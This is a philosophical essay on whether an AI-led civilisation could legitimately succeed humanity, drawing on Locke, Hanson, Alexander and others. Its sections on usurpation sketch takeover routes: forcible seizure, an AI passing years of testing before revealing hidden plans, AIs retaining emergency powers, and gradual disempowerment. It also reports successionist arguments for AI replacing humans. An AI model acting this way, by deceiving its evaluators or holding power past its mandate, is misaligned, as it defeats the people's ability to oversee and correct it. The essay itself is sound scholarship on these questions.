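# When an AI-led civilisation would count as humanity's legitimate heir

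## What it means to call AIs legitimate successors

Researchers, engineers and philosophers have argued for decades over whether artificial intelligence could take over from humans as the leading power in the world. A narrower question is whether AIs that did take over would hold their position by right. People have long asked this about kings and governments, and the terms used here come from those debates. A *successor* is whoever holds the leading position in the world after humans, legitimately or not. An *heir* is a successor whose position is legitimate, and a *usurper* is one that took the position without a right to it. A *title* is the ground for such a right, for instance consent or lawful inheritance. People are far from agreeing on what would give AIs a title to the whole world. Proposals include descent from humans, the way power passed, the values the AIs keep, the culture they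 share with us, the kind of minds they have, and how well things turn out.

Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic version of such a succession. In the optimistic one, AIs are much like humans but smarter, with hopes that differ from ours but are still recognisable as hopes. Humans and AIs live together in peace for a while, and some merge into cyborgs. The AIs and cyborgs then leave to settle the galaxy, while most humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they came to prefer robots to other humans. The robot confederacy remembers its human forebears fondly, and has art, political squabbles, and monuments to great robots of the past. In the pessimistic version, a paperclip maximiser, a standard example of a very capable machine with a pointless goal, kills all humans and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious,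 makes no art, and does science only to improve its paperclip machinery. It destroys the records of human history because they are also made of atoms it can use.

The first story feels like inheritance partly because nobody forces the humans out. The AIs also know and care where they came from, and what they do with the galaxy is recognisably the sort of thing humans do, even if their art would mean as little to us as *Ulysses* to a caveman. There is also someone conscious to enjoy it. The paperclip story has none of these features. The contrast is vivid but a poor test, because the stories differ in nearly every respect. A reader who recoils from the paperclips learns little about which difference caused the reaction. The confederacy might look just as bad if it had taken power by force, or if nothing in it felt anything.

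Alexander himself expects something between the two. He doubts the part of the happier story in which humans and AIs merge, which he thinks will not happen by default, and he cites chess as a precedent. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone, but now the human adds nothing. If Alexander is right, cyborgs will not provide the most literal link between the old rulers and the new, and the case for calling the AIs heirs has to rest on something else.

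### Accepted as rightful, or rightful in fact

In *Economy and Society*, published shortly after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe. He argued that rulers last longer when their subjects consider their commands binding than when they rely only on force or their subjects' self-interest. That belief could rest on old custom, devotion to an extraordinary leader, or trust in legal rules and the offices they create. Legitimacy in this sense is *perceived legitimacy*, which means that people accept a power as rightful. A sociologist can measure it without judging whether they are right.

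A power has *rightful legitimacy* if it actually has the right to its position, whatever people think, so no survey can establish it. A dictator may win sincere devotion through propaganda without having any right to rule, and the public may wrongly believe that a lawfully elected government won by fraud. The dictator's case seems more worrying for AIs, since a system able to run the world could presumably also persuade people to like it, and their acceptance would then be poor evidence that it had a right to rule.

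It also matters whose acceptance we have in mind, and when. People alive before the change are the only ones who can still refuse it, which gives their view special weight, but they know the least about what they would be agreeing to. People living under AI rule know what it is like, but their opinions have formed under that rule, and by then many of these people may be AIs. Later generations judge with hindsight, but from a position the succession gave them. William of Normandy won England in 1066 in a battle that killed its king, and some centuries later few of his successors' subjects thought the crown was stolen. Whether time can make a conquest rightful as well as accepted is an old dispute; lawyers call title by long possession *prescription*. The difficulty is worse for AIs, because the later generations might consist mostly of the successors. In Alexander's optimistic story, we learn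 that the robots think fondly of the humans, but not what the humans thought of the robots.

### Losing control and dying out

People use "AI succession" for two different events. In a *transfer of control*, AIs make the decisions that steer the world while humans live on. In *replacement*, humans have died out and only AIs remain. *Successionism*, the view that AIs should, or may well, take over from humanity, can cover either, so some critics divide it into two views. *Control successionism* holds that something other than human judgement should steer the future. In its mild form, incorruptible AIs take over much of the work of government; in its strong form, humans should not even direct their own lives. *Experiential successionism* holds that a universe where only AIs experience anything could have moral worth, and could even be better than ours. One can hold either view without the other.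 For example, someone may want AIs to govern but be horrified by the thought of human extinction, or think a universe of happy AIs would be splendid but insist that humans decide whether to bring it about.

Alexander (2026), in *Against Against Handover*, reserves "true successionism" for the view that AIs should take over and kill humans or override their interests, which he rejects. He finds *handoverism* plausible. On this view, humans put their own interests first, and aligned AIs (AIs that reliably act on those interests) may serve them best from positions of control. His argument starts from a liberal picture of the state as a service provider that supplies order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collect rubbish better than people do, we will automate rubbish collection, and he sees no reason to exempt legislators. His other reason is the risk of tyranny. Would-be tyrants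 fail in democracies because they need workers and soldiers, who can turn on them. AI may replace both, in which case keeping humans in charge could mean that a handful of people rule permanently.

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) considers the strongest of Alexander's five versions, in which humans who have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is aligned ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or how most people would have consented to it. Her disagreement with Alexander turns on whether directing one's own society has value apart from the services one receives. Even if it has none, providing good services may not be enough to make an AI government legitimate, since even a good water company needs a licence. Alexander compares the AI to a public servant, but that comparison is reassuring because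 a public servant has an employer who can dismiss him, and it would no longer reassure if nobody could dismiss the AI.

A transfer of control might also soon lead to replacement. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) uses "coexistence view" for the hope that humans could live alongside superior posthumans, by which Torres means both AIs and radically transformed humans. Torres thinks this hope is totally implausible, because humans would be useless in a world run by posthumans and would keep using resources that the posthumans could put to other purposes. This argument assumes that the posthumans would keep only what is useful to them. AIs that had retained human values might keep us for the same reasons people look after their elderly parents. Even so, humans would lack the bargaining power to enforce the arrangement after the transfer, so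 their survival would depend on the AIs' values not changing.

### A short history of the debate

The debate's habit of describing AIs as humanity's children comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which presented intelligent machines as our offspring. In 2015, a disagreement over the issue ended the friendship between Elon Musk and the Google co-founder Larry Page. At Musk's 44th birthday celebration, Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. Two years later, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in a blog post, quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, that we would be the first species to design our own descendants. He guessed that humans would either merge with digital intelligence or serve as its "biological bootloader" and fade away. (A bootloader is the small program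 that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.) Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession rather than resist it.

By then the view had a movement behind it. Sigal Samuel (2026), in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, traces part of its growth to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. E/acc favours building advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. In September 2025 Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium in New York that Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, had organised around the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also attended, but Samuel could name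 only the keynote speakers, so we can't tell from her report how many of the staff from those companies agreed with what they heard. She describes successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and who believe AIs could become our moral superiors. Those are separate claims, because being morally superior to us would not by itself make an AI our heir.

Critics soon asked why anyone would believe this. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, argued that people close to the development of AGI (AI with human-level ability across the board) feel a painful tension about their work, and that culture tends to supply them with stories that remove it, in which the builder is a hero and the future will be good. This plausibly explains why the idea spreads, though the idea may still be true. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people,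 "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, read the post as an attempt to calm nerves over layoffs. In October, by contrast, Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", as Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, and many readers understood him to be endorsing replacement.

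Alexander's essay on handover came out the same month and drew its own critics. Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, lists Alexander's godlike AI alongside much smaller surrenders, such as that of a speaker who filled every slide with words that Anthropic's AI Claude had obviously written. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also dislikes handover, but he knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as doomed, which is not to build superintelligent AIs. If he is right, anyone who intends to build them needs to explain what would make the resulting order legitimate.

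### Six test cases

A condition is *necessary* for legitimacy if no succession without it is legitimate, and *sufficient* if every succession with it is legitimate. Being at least thirty-five is necessary but not sufficient for becoming president of the United States. Checkmate is sufficient but not necessary for winning a game of chess, since the opponent may resign. A single counterexample refutes either kind of claim. One legitimate succession without consent would show that consent isn't necessary, and one illegitimate succession with consent would show that it isn't sufficient.

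Alexander's counterexample is an alien fleet heading for Earth, whose intercepted messages reveal a plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, distinct individuals with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. If that is the right side to take, excellent minds are not enough to entitle a species to somebody else's planet. The example can't show what else is needed, because several things could disqualify the aliens. They come uninvited, have no human ancestry or share in human culture, and mean to kill everyone. Alexander emphasises the basic rights to life, liberty and property, but someone who cared mainly about ancestry could reach the same verdict. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force.

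To separate the ingredients, we have to change them one at a time. Case A in the table is a transfer of control with about as much in its favour as one could have, and each of the other cases changes one feature of it.

| Case | What happens | Feature of A that changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Humans openly invite conscious AIs to take the lead. The AIs keep human values and care for human culture, and humans live on as a free minority. | None |
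| B | The AIs seize power by force. | How power passes: force instead of invitation |
| C | Power passes through many small delegations, and nobody decides on the whole. | How power passes: drift instead of invitation |
| D | After some centuries the AIs' values have changed beyond recognition. | Lasting values |
| E | The AIs have no interest in human art, customs or history. | Shared culture |
| F | The AIs feel nothing. | Consciousness |

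Everything else in A stays fixed, even where that is hard to believe. The AIs in Case B still have human values and still leave humans free afterwards, although they didn't ask humans first. In Case F, "care for human culture" can only mean that the AIs preserve it and carry it on, since they have no feelings about it.

If Case B is illegitimate, then kept values, shared culture, consciousness and the survival of free humans are not sufficient for legitimacy, even together. That verdict would also be strong evidence that an invitation is necessary, but it would not prove it, because B involves violence as well as a lack of consent. Case C has neither an invitation nor violence, so a reader who condemns B but not C probably objects to the force. C is an example of what is called *gradual disempowerment*, in which humans lose influence through many small delegations, without any seizure of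 power. It is also the case where perceived and rightful legitimacy could most easily differ, since people may accept each delegation without ever considering whether they accept the combined result.

Some readers will reject Case A itself, for instance because they think no generation may give away the next generation's self-government. They will also reject B to F, so the comparisons can't show them which of the altered features matters. Accepting A also doesn't commit a reader to accepting the replacement of humanity, because humans live on in all six cases. Nor can the table test whether descent from humans makes AIs legitimate heirs. Humans built the AIs in every case, so if building a mind makes it one's descendant, it does so equally in all six.

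## Whether AIs made by humans are their descendants

Some people who look forward to AI succession claim that AIs would be our heirs by descent, much as kings have usually claimed their thrones by birth. A *descendant*, in a broad sense, is a being that exists because of earlier beings and inherits traits from them, by genes or otherwise. AIs that humans built and trained on human writing fit this definition, but it is less clear that fitting it gives them a right to anything of ours.

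Moravec, whose *Mind Children* made the comparison with offspring famous, imagined that machines would work for us for a time and then leave, like grown children, while humanity died out quietly, as old parents do. Richard Sutton, speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable: no government or shared plan unites humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will in time gain resources and power. But he said it is "our choice" whether AIs count as our offspring, and that we can take pride in what they achieve or be horrified that they aren't us. He admitted it was strange that anyone could choose something people feel so strongly about. If he is right that we can, a person who doesn't regard AIs as offspring isn't mistaken, and the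 AIs can't base a claim against that person on kinship.

### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson considers it a plain fact that AIs made by humans descend from us. In his 2023 Quillette article, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he wrote that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", and he defended calling them descendants in a blog post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* Together, the two pieces make a five-step argument.

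1. "Descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of selection. Some things tend to cause similar things in the future, which have the same tendency. Such things spread, and the later ones are descendants of the earlier ones. DNA is only one way for this to happen.
2. Humans now evolve mainly through culture. Hanson calls "genes" whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. Most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years (the blog post has hundreds of thousands).
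3. AIs inherit that culture. We are giving them laughter, friendship, music, markets, law and much else, and they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they build.
4. Evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones.
5. So we should indulge the AIs, and to fight them for being strange would be a "huge evolutionary mistake".

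Hanson accepts that the first step makes descendants very common. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, those pebbles are technically your descendants, though poor ones, because they share few of your features and soon stop rolling. A self-copying computer virus produces a longer line of descendants, especially if it can vary the copies. A novelist's descendants include the novel and any authors it influences. Hanson therefore needs a second test to decide which descendants are worth indulging. He favours those that inherit more of your features, need your support most, do least harm to your other descendants, and are likely to spread widely in many different circumstances.

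Hanson thinks advanced AIs do well on this test, but the answer depends on when we apply it. AIs need our support while they rely on us for chips and electricity, but not once they run the world. Our other descendants include our children, and the debate over AI risk is about whether AIs would harm them. By Hanson's standards, the case for helping young AIs is stronger than the case for letting grown ones take over.

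### Two lines of inheritance

Shakespeare's last direct descendant, his granddaughter Elizabeth Barnard, died in 1670. Everyone who has written in English since then has inherited something from him, but we still say that his line died out. Both statements are true because he left both a biological and a literary inheritance, and only the literary one is still being passed on.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memes (ideas and habits that people copy from one another), mainly argues that Hanson muddles several lines of human inheritance, each with its own generations. AIs would probably inherit our memes but none of our DNA. Someone who objects to being replaced is therefore siding with one line against a competing one, which is not an evolutionary mistake. The post adds that the gut bacteria we excrete are our descendants on Hanson's definition. Hanson could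 accept the bacteria as readily as he accepts the pebbles. The main objection is harder to answer, because his definition gives no reason to prefer the cultural line over the genetic one when they conflict.

They may be in conflict already. The same blog attributes falling birth rates to memes. People once learned most of what they knew from their families, so an idea that left its carriers childless would soon disappear with them. Now ideas pass mainly between strangers and can spread even if the people who hold them have few children. This is only one explanation of the fall in fertility, but a culture could thrive at the expense of the people who carry it.

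AIs would be descendants of people whose genetic line had ended, but only by cultural descent. A novelist who cares more about her books than about having grandchildren may find that enough. Her neighbour may disagree without either of them being wrong about biology.

Another difficulty is whose descendants the AIs are. A child has two parents, but a model trained on written text inherits a great deal from people who wrote a lot in widely used languages, and very little directly from a farmer who wrote nothing. If descent gave AIs the right to inherit the world, she could object that other people's descendants were taking over her world. Hanson might correctly reply that she shares laughter and friendship with everyone who did write, but she may not share their language, religion or way of life.

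Sutton's view raises a different problem for Hanson. Sutton told Patel that humans, animals and plants are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. In his view, AIs belong to a new age of design, and may one day be designed entirely by other AIs, with no replication. If so, the theory behind Hanson's definition fits them badly. A designer who understands a mind can leave out any trait it dislikes, so whether laughter and liberty were passed on would depend on what each generation of designers wanted.

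### Descendants who are also rivals

Hanson supports the fourth step with an analogy to space settlement. Suppose someone wanted to ban leaving Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber those on Earth and might kill them. Hanson answers that it might make sense to take sides once both groups exist, but that until then evolution gives us no general reason to favour one kind of descendant over the other. He thinks we are in the same position with AIs, which will spread into the space of possible minds as settlers spread into physical space. He allows one exception, for people who expect their own descendants to be less well suited to space. With AIs, that exception covers nearly everybody, because our grandchildren will presumably be human and, if AIs come to do everything better, will be less well suited to the new conditions.

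The story also works only for a limited time. AIs that take over from humans must first exist alongside them, and by Hanson's own reasoning we may then take sides. He nearly concedes this in another post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. He argues that human culture is very plastic, that it has changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that these will probably change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. Even without runaway AI, then, our descendants may have values very different from ours while we are still alive. We would be in conflict with them, and they would be stronger. Hanson wants to show that AI is a less special worry than people think, and he asks whether it can matter so much that AIs come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting. Perhaps it can't, but then descendants of either kind can be rivals, and step four's advice about them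 is contradictory.

Children can come into serious conflict with their parents and still be their descendants. In 1658 the Mughal prince Aurangzeb took the throne and imprisoned his father, the emperor Shah Jahan, in the fort at Agra for more than seven years, but nobody doubted that Aurangzeb was his son. Milder versions of the same conflict occur in many species. Robert Trivers explained in 1974 that a mother is equally related to all her offspring, while each of them is more closely related to itself than to its siblings, so each does best by getting more food and care than is best for her to give.

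### From what selection favours to what we should favour

If every step up to the fourth is true, fighting the AIs would be a mistake by the standard of natural selection. But so is contraception, and few people give it up for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* calls the attempt to draw moral instructions from evolution *prescriptive evolutionary ethics*. The usual problem with it is that we can't infer which traits deserve to spread from which ones spread in the past.

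Hanson can be read as making a more modest claim, that people fear AIs because of an old instinct against strange and powerful outsiders, and that this instinct is misplaced when the outsiders are our own offspring. This is a fair reply to someone whose only objection is instinctive fear. It is a weaker reply to the reader who commented on Hanson's post on fear that he liked new technology, but that superhuman AI could well end the human race, as humans have ended many less intelligent species. That reader was making an inference about what AIs might do, which can't be refuted by explaining where instincts come from.

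The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* gives reasons to distrust both of the instincts Hanson describes. It argues that evolution is least likely to have made our judgement reliable on questions such as how to treat distant strangers or how to distribute risks across a society. Deciding whether to hand the world to a new kind of mind involves both questions. If so, we should discount both our fear of outsiders and our fondness for offspring.

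Even the biology behind the fondness is doubtful for AIs. William Hamilton's rule, from 1964, says that a gene for helping a relative spreads when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *B* is how many more offspring the relative has as a result, and *C* is how many fewer the helper has. For a child *r* is one half, so the gene spreads if the child gains more than twice what the parent loses. For an AI *r* is zero, so no benefit is large enough to make the gene spread. Hanson would want to measure *r* by shared culture instead. A habit of helping AIs could spread if the AIs copied it, but habits can spread even when they ruin the people who have them.

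*The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that how much we should fear a superhuman computer depends on whether it evolved by natural selection. Selection tends to produce selfish, aggressive creatures, and altruism appears only under certain conditions, such as close kinship. This is a problem for Hanson, because AIs that more closely resemble products of selection fit his definition of descendants better but are also more likely to push rivals aside. An instinct to indulge one's offspring also does not imply that the offspring will indulge their parents, especially parents who are no longer useful to them.

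### What parenthood bundles together

The word "child" makes these arguments more persuasive because parents ordinarily cause a child to exist, resemble it, bring it up, and have a duty to care for it. These four things go together so often that we seldom have to ask which of them makes a child ours.

Adoption shows that people can be kin without sharing genes and without one having made the other. Adoptive parents didn't cause their child to exist and usually share no more genes with the child than with a stranger's child. They commonly love the child as other parents love theirs, and many legal systems give adopted children the same right to inherit.

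Many parents would still call a son theirs if he had their genes but rejected their religion, their politics and their company. This suggests that likeness of character isn't essential either, but the case is harder to interpret because they also brought him up, and that may be why they still think of him as theirs. A man who donated sperm thirty years ago and has never met the resulting child has no such history. He may be curious about the child or indifferent, and neither attitude seems unnatural. Most parents would probably say their children are theirs because of the years they spent together, and having caused someone to exist seems to create a weaker bond.

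If parents' feeling for their children comes mostly from raising them, few people have much reason to see AIs as their children, because the staff of a handful of companies train the models. Everyone else contributed text, mostly without knowing it, and that role is closer to a sperm donor's than to that of a parent who raises a child.

Likeness may still matter for how people respond to AIs. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) describes parental feeling as hormonal and organic, and adds that we have a similarly deep impulse to be kind to things that look and act like us. It recommends that robots meant to have the standing of offspring should have expressive faces and only four limbs, since cephalopods such as octopuses get little moral consideration despite their intelligence. This is plausible as a prediction about which AIs people would see as legitimate heirs. It is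 also a little alarming, because a manufacturer could make an AI seem more like kin by improving its face, without giving it any more right to rule.

A reader of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objected that people rarely care about descendants as such. They care about particular people they know, and about humanity in general because of shared traits such as the capacity for human-like experience. An AI with such experience might earn the same concern. But it would earn that concern by being like us, so an alien with the same traits would have an equally good claim.

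### What makers owe, and who gets the house

The duty of care doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2015) imagine a robot with a mind like a human's that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he replies that it owes him its life and should be grateful for the time it had. They compare him to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who have a child, decide on his ninth birthday that they would prefer a boat, and kill him painlessly. The couple's excuse is that they wouldn't have had him if they had known they must support him until eighteen, and that he had eight happy years. That excuse is monstrous, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think the robot owner's is about as bad.

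They also hold that we would owe such an AI more than we owe a human stranger, because we would be responsible for its existence and probably for many of its features, perhaps even its default level of happiness. Parenthood is the closest model when the AI depends on its maker and its maker shapes it as it grows. The model fits less well if the AI has mature judgement from the start, and a god's relation to its creatures may fit better if the maker controls everything about the AI's world. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, suggest another comparison, with an owner's duties to a pet. Those duties can be serious without giving the pet any claim to inherit the owner's property.

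Schwitzgebel (2023), in *We Shouldn't "Box" Superintelligent AIs*, argues that if our AI "children" are persons, they deserve freedom and a chance to explore values that may differ from ours. He thinks that testing such an AI by shutting it in a simulated world would wrong it, as the producers wrong Truman in *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme. One reader pointed out that parents confine children all the time, until they can cope with the world. Another imagined a brilliant grown-up child whose parents think he is 75% likely to be plotting to kill nearly everyone and cover the Earth in paperclip factories, and argued that they could surely take extreme measures to stop him. Schwitzgebel allows that very large risks can justify violating a person's rights. But he says that if we can't accept the risk of treating AI persons properly,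 we shouldn't create them. That would wrong nobody, just as a couple who decide against having children wrong nobody.

Patel took a more limited lesson from parenthood in his reply to Sutton. He argued that parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president, but can teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm in case he becomes one. Sutton asked whether there were values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but he thought people could still give a child a good education.

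The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) objects to making AI persons at all. He argues that whoever designs a person chooses its basic purposes, and so treats it as a mere means, even if the purpose is that it should live its own free life. By this reasoning, it would be wrong to build AI persons even so that they could inherit the world.

Even if Schwitzgebel is right about everything we would owe AIs, they would not be entitled to inherit from us while we are alive. Parents owe a child food, schooling and a fair start in life. A grown daughter can insist that her parents not lock her in, but she can't insist that they move out of their house. The legal maxim *nemo est heres viventis* means that nobody is the heir of a living person. Where parents can choose their heirs, they can usually change their wills until they die. Where the law reserves a share for the children, as in France, the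 children still don't inherit until a parent dies. Humans are alive in all six test cases, so descent would at most give the AIs an expectation of inheriting.

Children sometimes take charge of living parents. A court may appoint a daughter to manage the affairs of a father with dementia, and AIs might say that humanity is in a comparable state. But her authority comes from his incapacity and the court's decision. The court could have appointed a stranger instead, and either guardian would have to act for the father's benefit.

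In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) wants AI persons to be "self-respecting peers" of humans. They would refuse to be servants, rebel if we oppressed them, and insist on their turn with the library books. This ideal is also some way from inheritance, since a peer is entitled to a turn, and perhaps to a vote. If AI persons came to outnumber us, equal votes might eventually give them the government, but their claim to it would then rest on an election rather than inheritance.

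### Descent as a title to the world

We can test whether a legitimate successor must descend from us by replacing the AIs in Case A with visitors from another star whose values happen to be much like ours, while keeping everything else the same, including the open invitation. The visitors' values must have arisen without our influence, because on Hanson's definition anyone who learned them from us would already be a descendant. Some people would find this sadder than Case A, since nothing that came from us would be in charge. But it is hard to see why the invitation should be valid only for the AIs, so anyone who accepts Case A should conclude that descent isn't necessary. Alexander's alien fleet doesn't count against this, because it came uninvited and meant to kill us.

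Descent isn't sufficient either, since the paperclip maximiser was built by human engineers and learned its physics and metallurgy from us. Hanson could answer that it inherits too few of our features to be worth indulging, but that would make resemblance the test rather than descent. By his standard of spreading widely in many circumstances, it would be an excellent descendant. Closer descent wouldn't be enough. Patel reminded Sutton that the Nazis were human, and that we would be quite concerned about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over who holds power anyway, and that much depends on how one feels about change, but neither point gives such a generation a right to rule.

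Descent may still count for something once nobody is left to object. Suppose a plague killed every human, and both our AIs and some aliens wanted the Earth. If they were otherwise equally deserving, many people would favour the AIs, much as the law gives the property of someone who dies without a will to the next of kin. Such a claim holds only against other claimants after the owner has died, so it would not entitle AIs to take the Earth from living humans.

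## What makes a successor a usurper, and whether consent could prevent it

A usurper holds a position that belongs to somebody else. In his Second Treatise of Government (1690), the English philosopher John Locke defined usurpation as "the exercise of power which another hath a right to", and tyranny as the exercise of power that nobody could have a right to, such as a power to plunder one's own subjects (Teaching American History, *Second Treatise Chapters 16-19*). A usurper may leave every law and office unchanged and still have no right to rule, because a lawful government includes rules for choosing who governs, and the people have agreed only to whoever those rules pick. Locke thought a usurper could gain that right only if the people became free to refuse him and then actually accepted him, so support from people who can't safely withhold it doesn't count.

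In the 1350s, the Italian jurist Bartolus of Sassoferrato distinguished the tyrant who has no just title from the one who has a title but rules badly, in *On the Tyrant* (English edition, Cambridge University Press, 2024). One fault can occur without the other. Catherine the Great had no claim by birth to the Russian throne when she took it from her husband in a coup in 1762, yet she founded schools and hospitals, though she did little for the serfs. Ivan the Terrible inherited the throne in Moscow lawfully, but in 1570 his men killed thousands of his own subjects in Novgorod.

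Like Catherine, the AIs in Case B seize power by force, but they are kinder and leave humans free. Their good conduct means they aren't tyrants, but they are still usurpers unless good results can eventually make up for lacking the right to rule. An AI government that humans had properly invited could also turn cruel, and it would then deserve to lose power even though it was never a usurper.

Judging rulers by their conduct is hard. Bartolus of Sassoferrato made the common good the final test of tyranny, but he admitted that even legitimate governments sometimes have to do things that Aristotle thought tyrannical. People living under a far more intelligent system might not understand what it was doing even as roughly as a fourteenth-century citizen understood what his lord was doing. They would then have more reason to look at how the system came to power, because that would be easier to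 check.

Locke's definition also requires a victim who had a right to the power taken. Nobody has a right to be the world's leading power, so the United States usurped nothing when it overtook Britain in the twentieth century. AIs that settled the galaxy and left the Earth alone could likewise succeed humanity without usurping anything. But humans do have a right to their lives, their property and the governments they have set up, and an AI becomes a usurper by taking those.

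Locke held that where a country has more land than its inhabitants use, anyone may use the rest, and English colonists in America relied on similar arguments. An AI that could build data centres on pasture might use the same reasoning to claim nearly all human land as unused. Anyone who thinks the colonists were wrong should also think that humans may keep land they use inefficiently.

### Conquest, fraud and purchase

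Conquest is the clearest case of usurpation. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander compares humans who resist his alien fleet to a Native American who would rather not have English colonists wipe out his people. Calling that preference racist would be very strange, and calling ours speciesist seems strange for the same reason. He adds that if the aliens want to kill us, they aren't as superior as they think. Locke similarly thought that a king has less excuse for robbing his subjects because he already has more than they do, and better education and advisers. By that reasoning, if the aliens' minds are as fine as they believe, their conduct is worse.

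A usurper doesn't become legitimate by getting a signature afterwards. Locke imagines a robber who breaks into a house and forces the owner, at dagger point, to seal a deed to the estate. The deed is worthless, and so is a treaty that a conqueror extracts in the same way. If the AIs in Case B produced a document in which humanity accepted their rule, we should first check whether the humans signed it before or after they lost.

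The AIs might answer that they won power in a just war, for example by rising up against companies that had kept AI persons as slaves. Locke gives a just conqueror absolute power over the lives of those who fought unjustly, but no authority over people who took no part or over the children of those who did. The conqueror may take goods to pay for the damage, but not the country's land, which is worth more than the damage. Locke puts the damage of a war at a year or two of a country's produce, and seldom four or five. The conqueror must also take less if the losers' children would otherwise starve. On these terms the AIs could keep their freedom and claim compensation from their former owners, perhaps a great deal of it, but they would have no right to govern people who took no part in the slavery or the war.

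An AI might instead gain power by lying. It could behave well through years of testing and reveal other plans only after humans had given it control of the courts and the army. Locke thought that entering a house peacefully and then keeping the owner out by force is in effect the same as breaking in. The humans here consented, but they were mistaken about what they were consenting to. Smaller lies are harder to judge. Candidates for office often exaggerate, and courts don't annul elections for it. A sensible test is whether people would still have consented if they had known the truth, and an AI that had hidden a wish to be rid of us would plainly fail it.

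Suppose AIs earn money honestly and buy power stations, ports, farmland and data centres, each from a willing seller at a fair price, until they own everything that matters. They would have valid title to all of it and would have used neither force nor lies. Something like this has happened on a small scale. In the 1880s the railway-carriage manufacturer George Pullman built a town near Chicago for his workers, and his company owned the houses, the shops and the church. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the town, because its charter to make carriages didn't allow it to run a town.

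Locke implies that a rich man who owned a whole country would still have no right to seize his poor neighbour's cottage and garden. Owning land doesn't give the owner authority over neighbours, so AIs could lawfully buy the world's assets and still have no right to make its laws. This might not help humans much in practice, because whoever owns all the food and electricity can get its way without passing laws, and tenants who object have nowhere else to live. Locke's rule about the defeated side's starving children may be more useful to humans, since it makes even a valid claim to goods give way to people who would die without them.

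### Powers lent and never returned

In the Roman Republic, a dictator was a magistrate who held emergency powers for at most six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus resigned after about two weeks in 458 BC, while Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Governments might lend AIs similar powers during a pandemic, or during a cyberattack too fast for human operators to follow. The AIs would start with a strong claim to these powers, but they would become usurpers just by keeping them after the emergency ended.

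In an example from Locke, a traveller hands a man £100 to hold while he gets off his horse. When the traveller has mounted again, the man refuses to return the money and draws his sword. He accepted the money innocently and became a thief only by keeping it. Emergencies are less clear, because somebody has to decide when they have ended. People would probably ask the AIs, who would know most about the danger but also have most to gain from its continuing.

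### Power that drifts away

In Case C there is no emergency, and no moment at which anyone hands over very much. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how humans could lose control of the world in this way even if no AI ever sought power. They start with why economies and states serve people as well as they do. People bring some of this about deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting. But they think much of it is a by-product of economies and states needing people to function. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of America's GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so firms need people both to make things and to buy them. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to let them be represented.

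AIs that did the work better and more cheaply would remove the need for human workers. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. People would stop training for jobs that machines were about to take, so fewer would be able to take the work back. Companies that profited from automation would use their money to win over governments and the public. For a long time this might look like prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative disempowerment* when people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy, and *absolute disempowerment* when they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

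*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose influence. A long stall in AI research might stop the process halfway. This possibility affects how likely Case C is, but not whether the AIs would have a legitimate claim if it happened.

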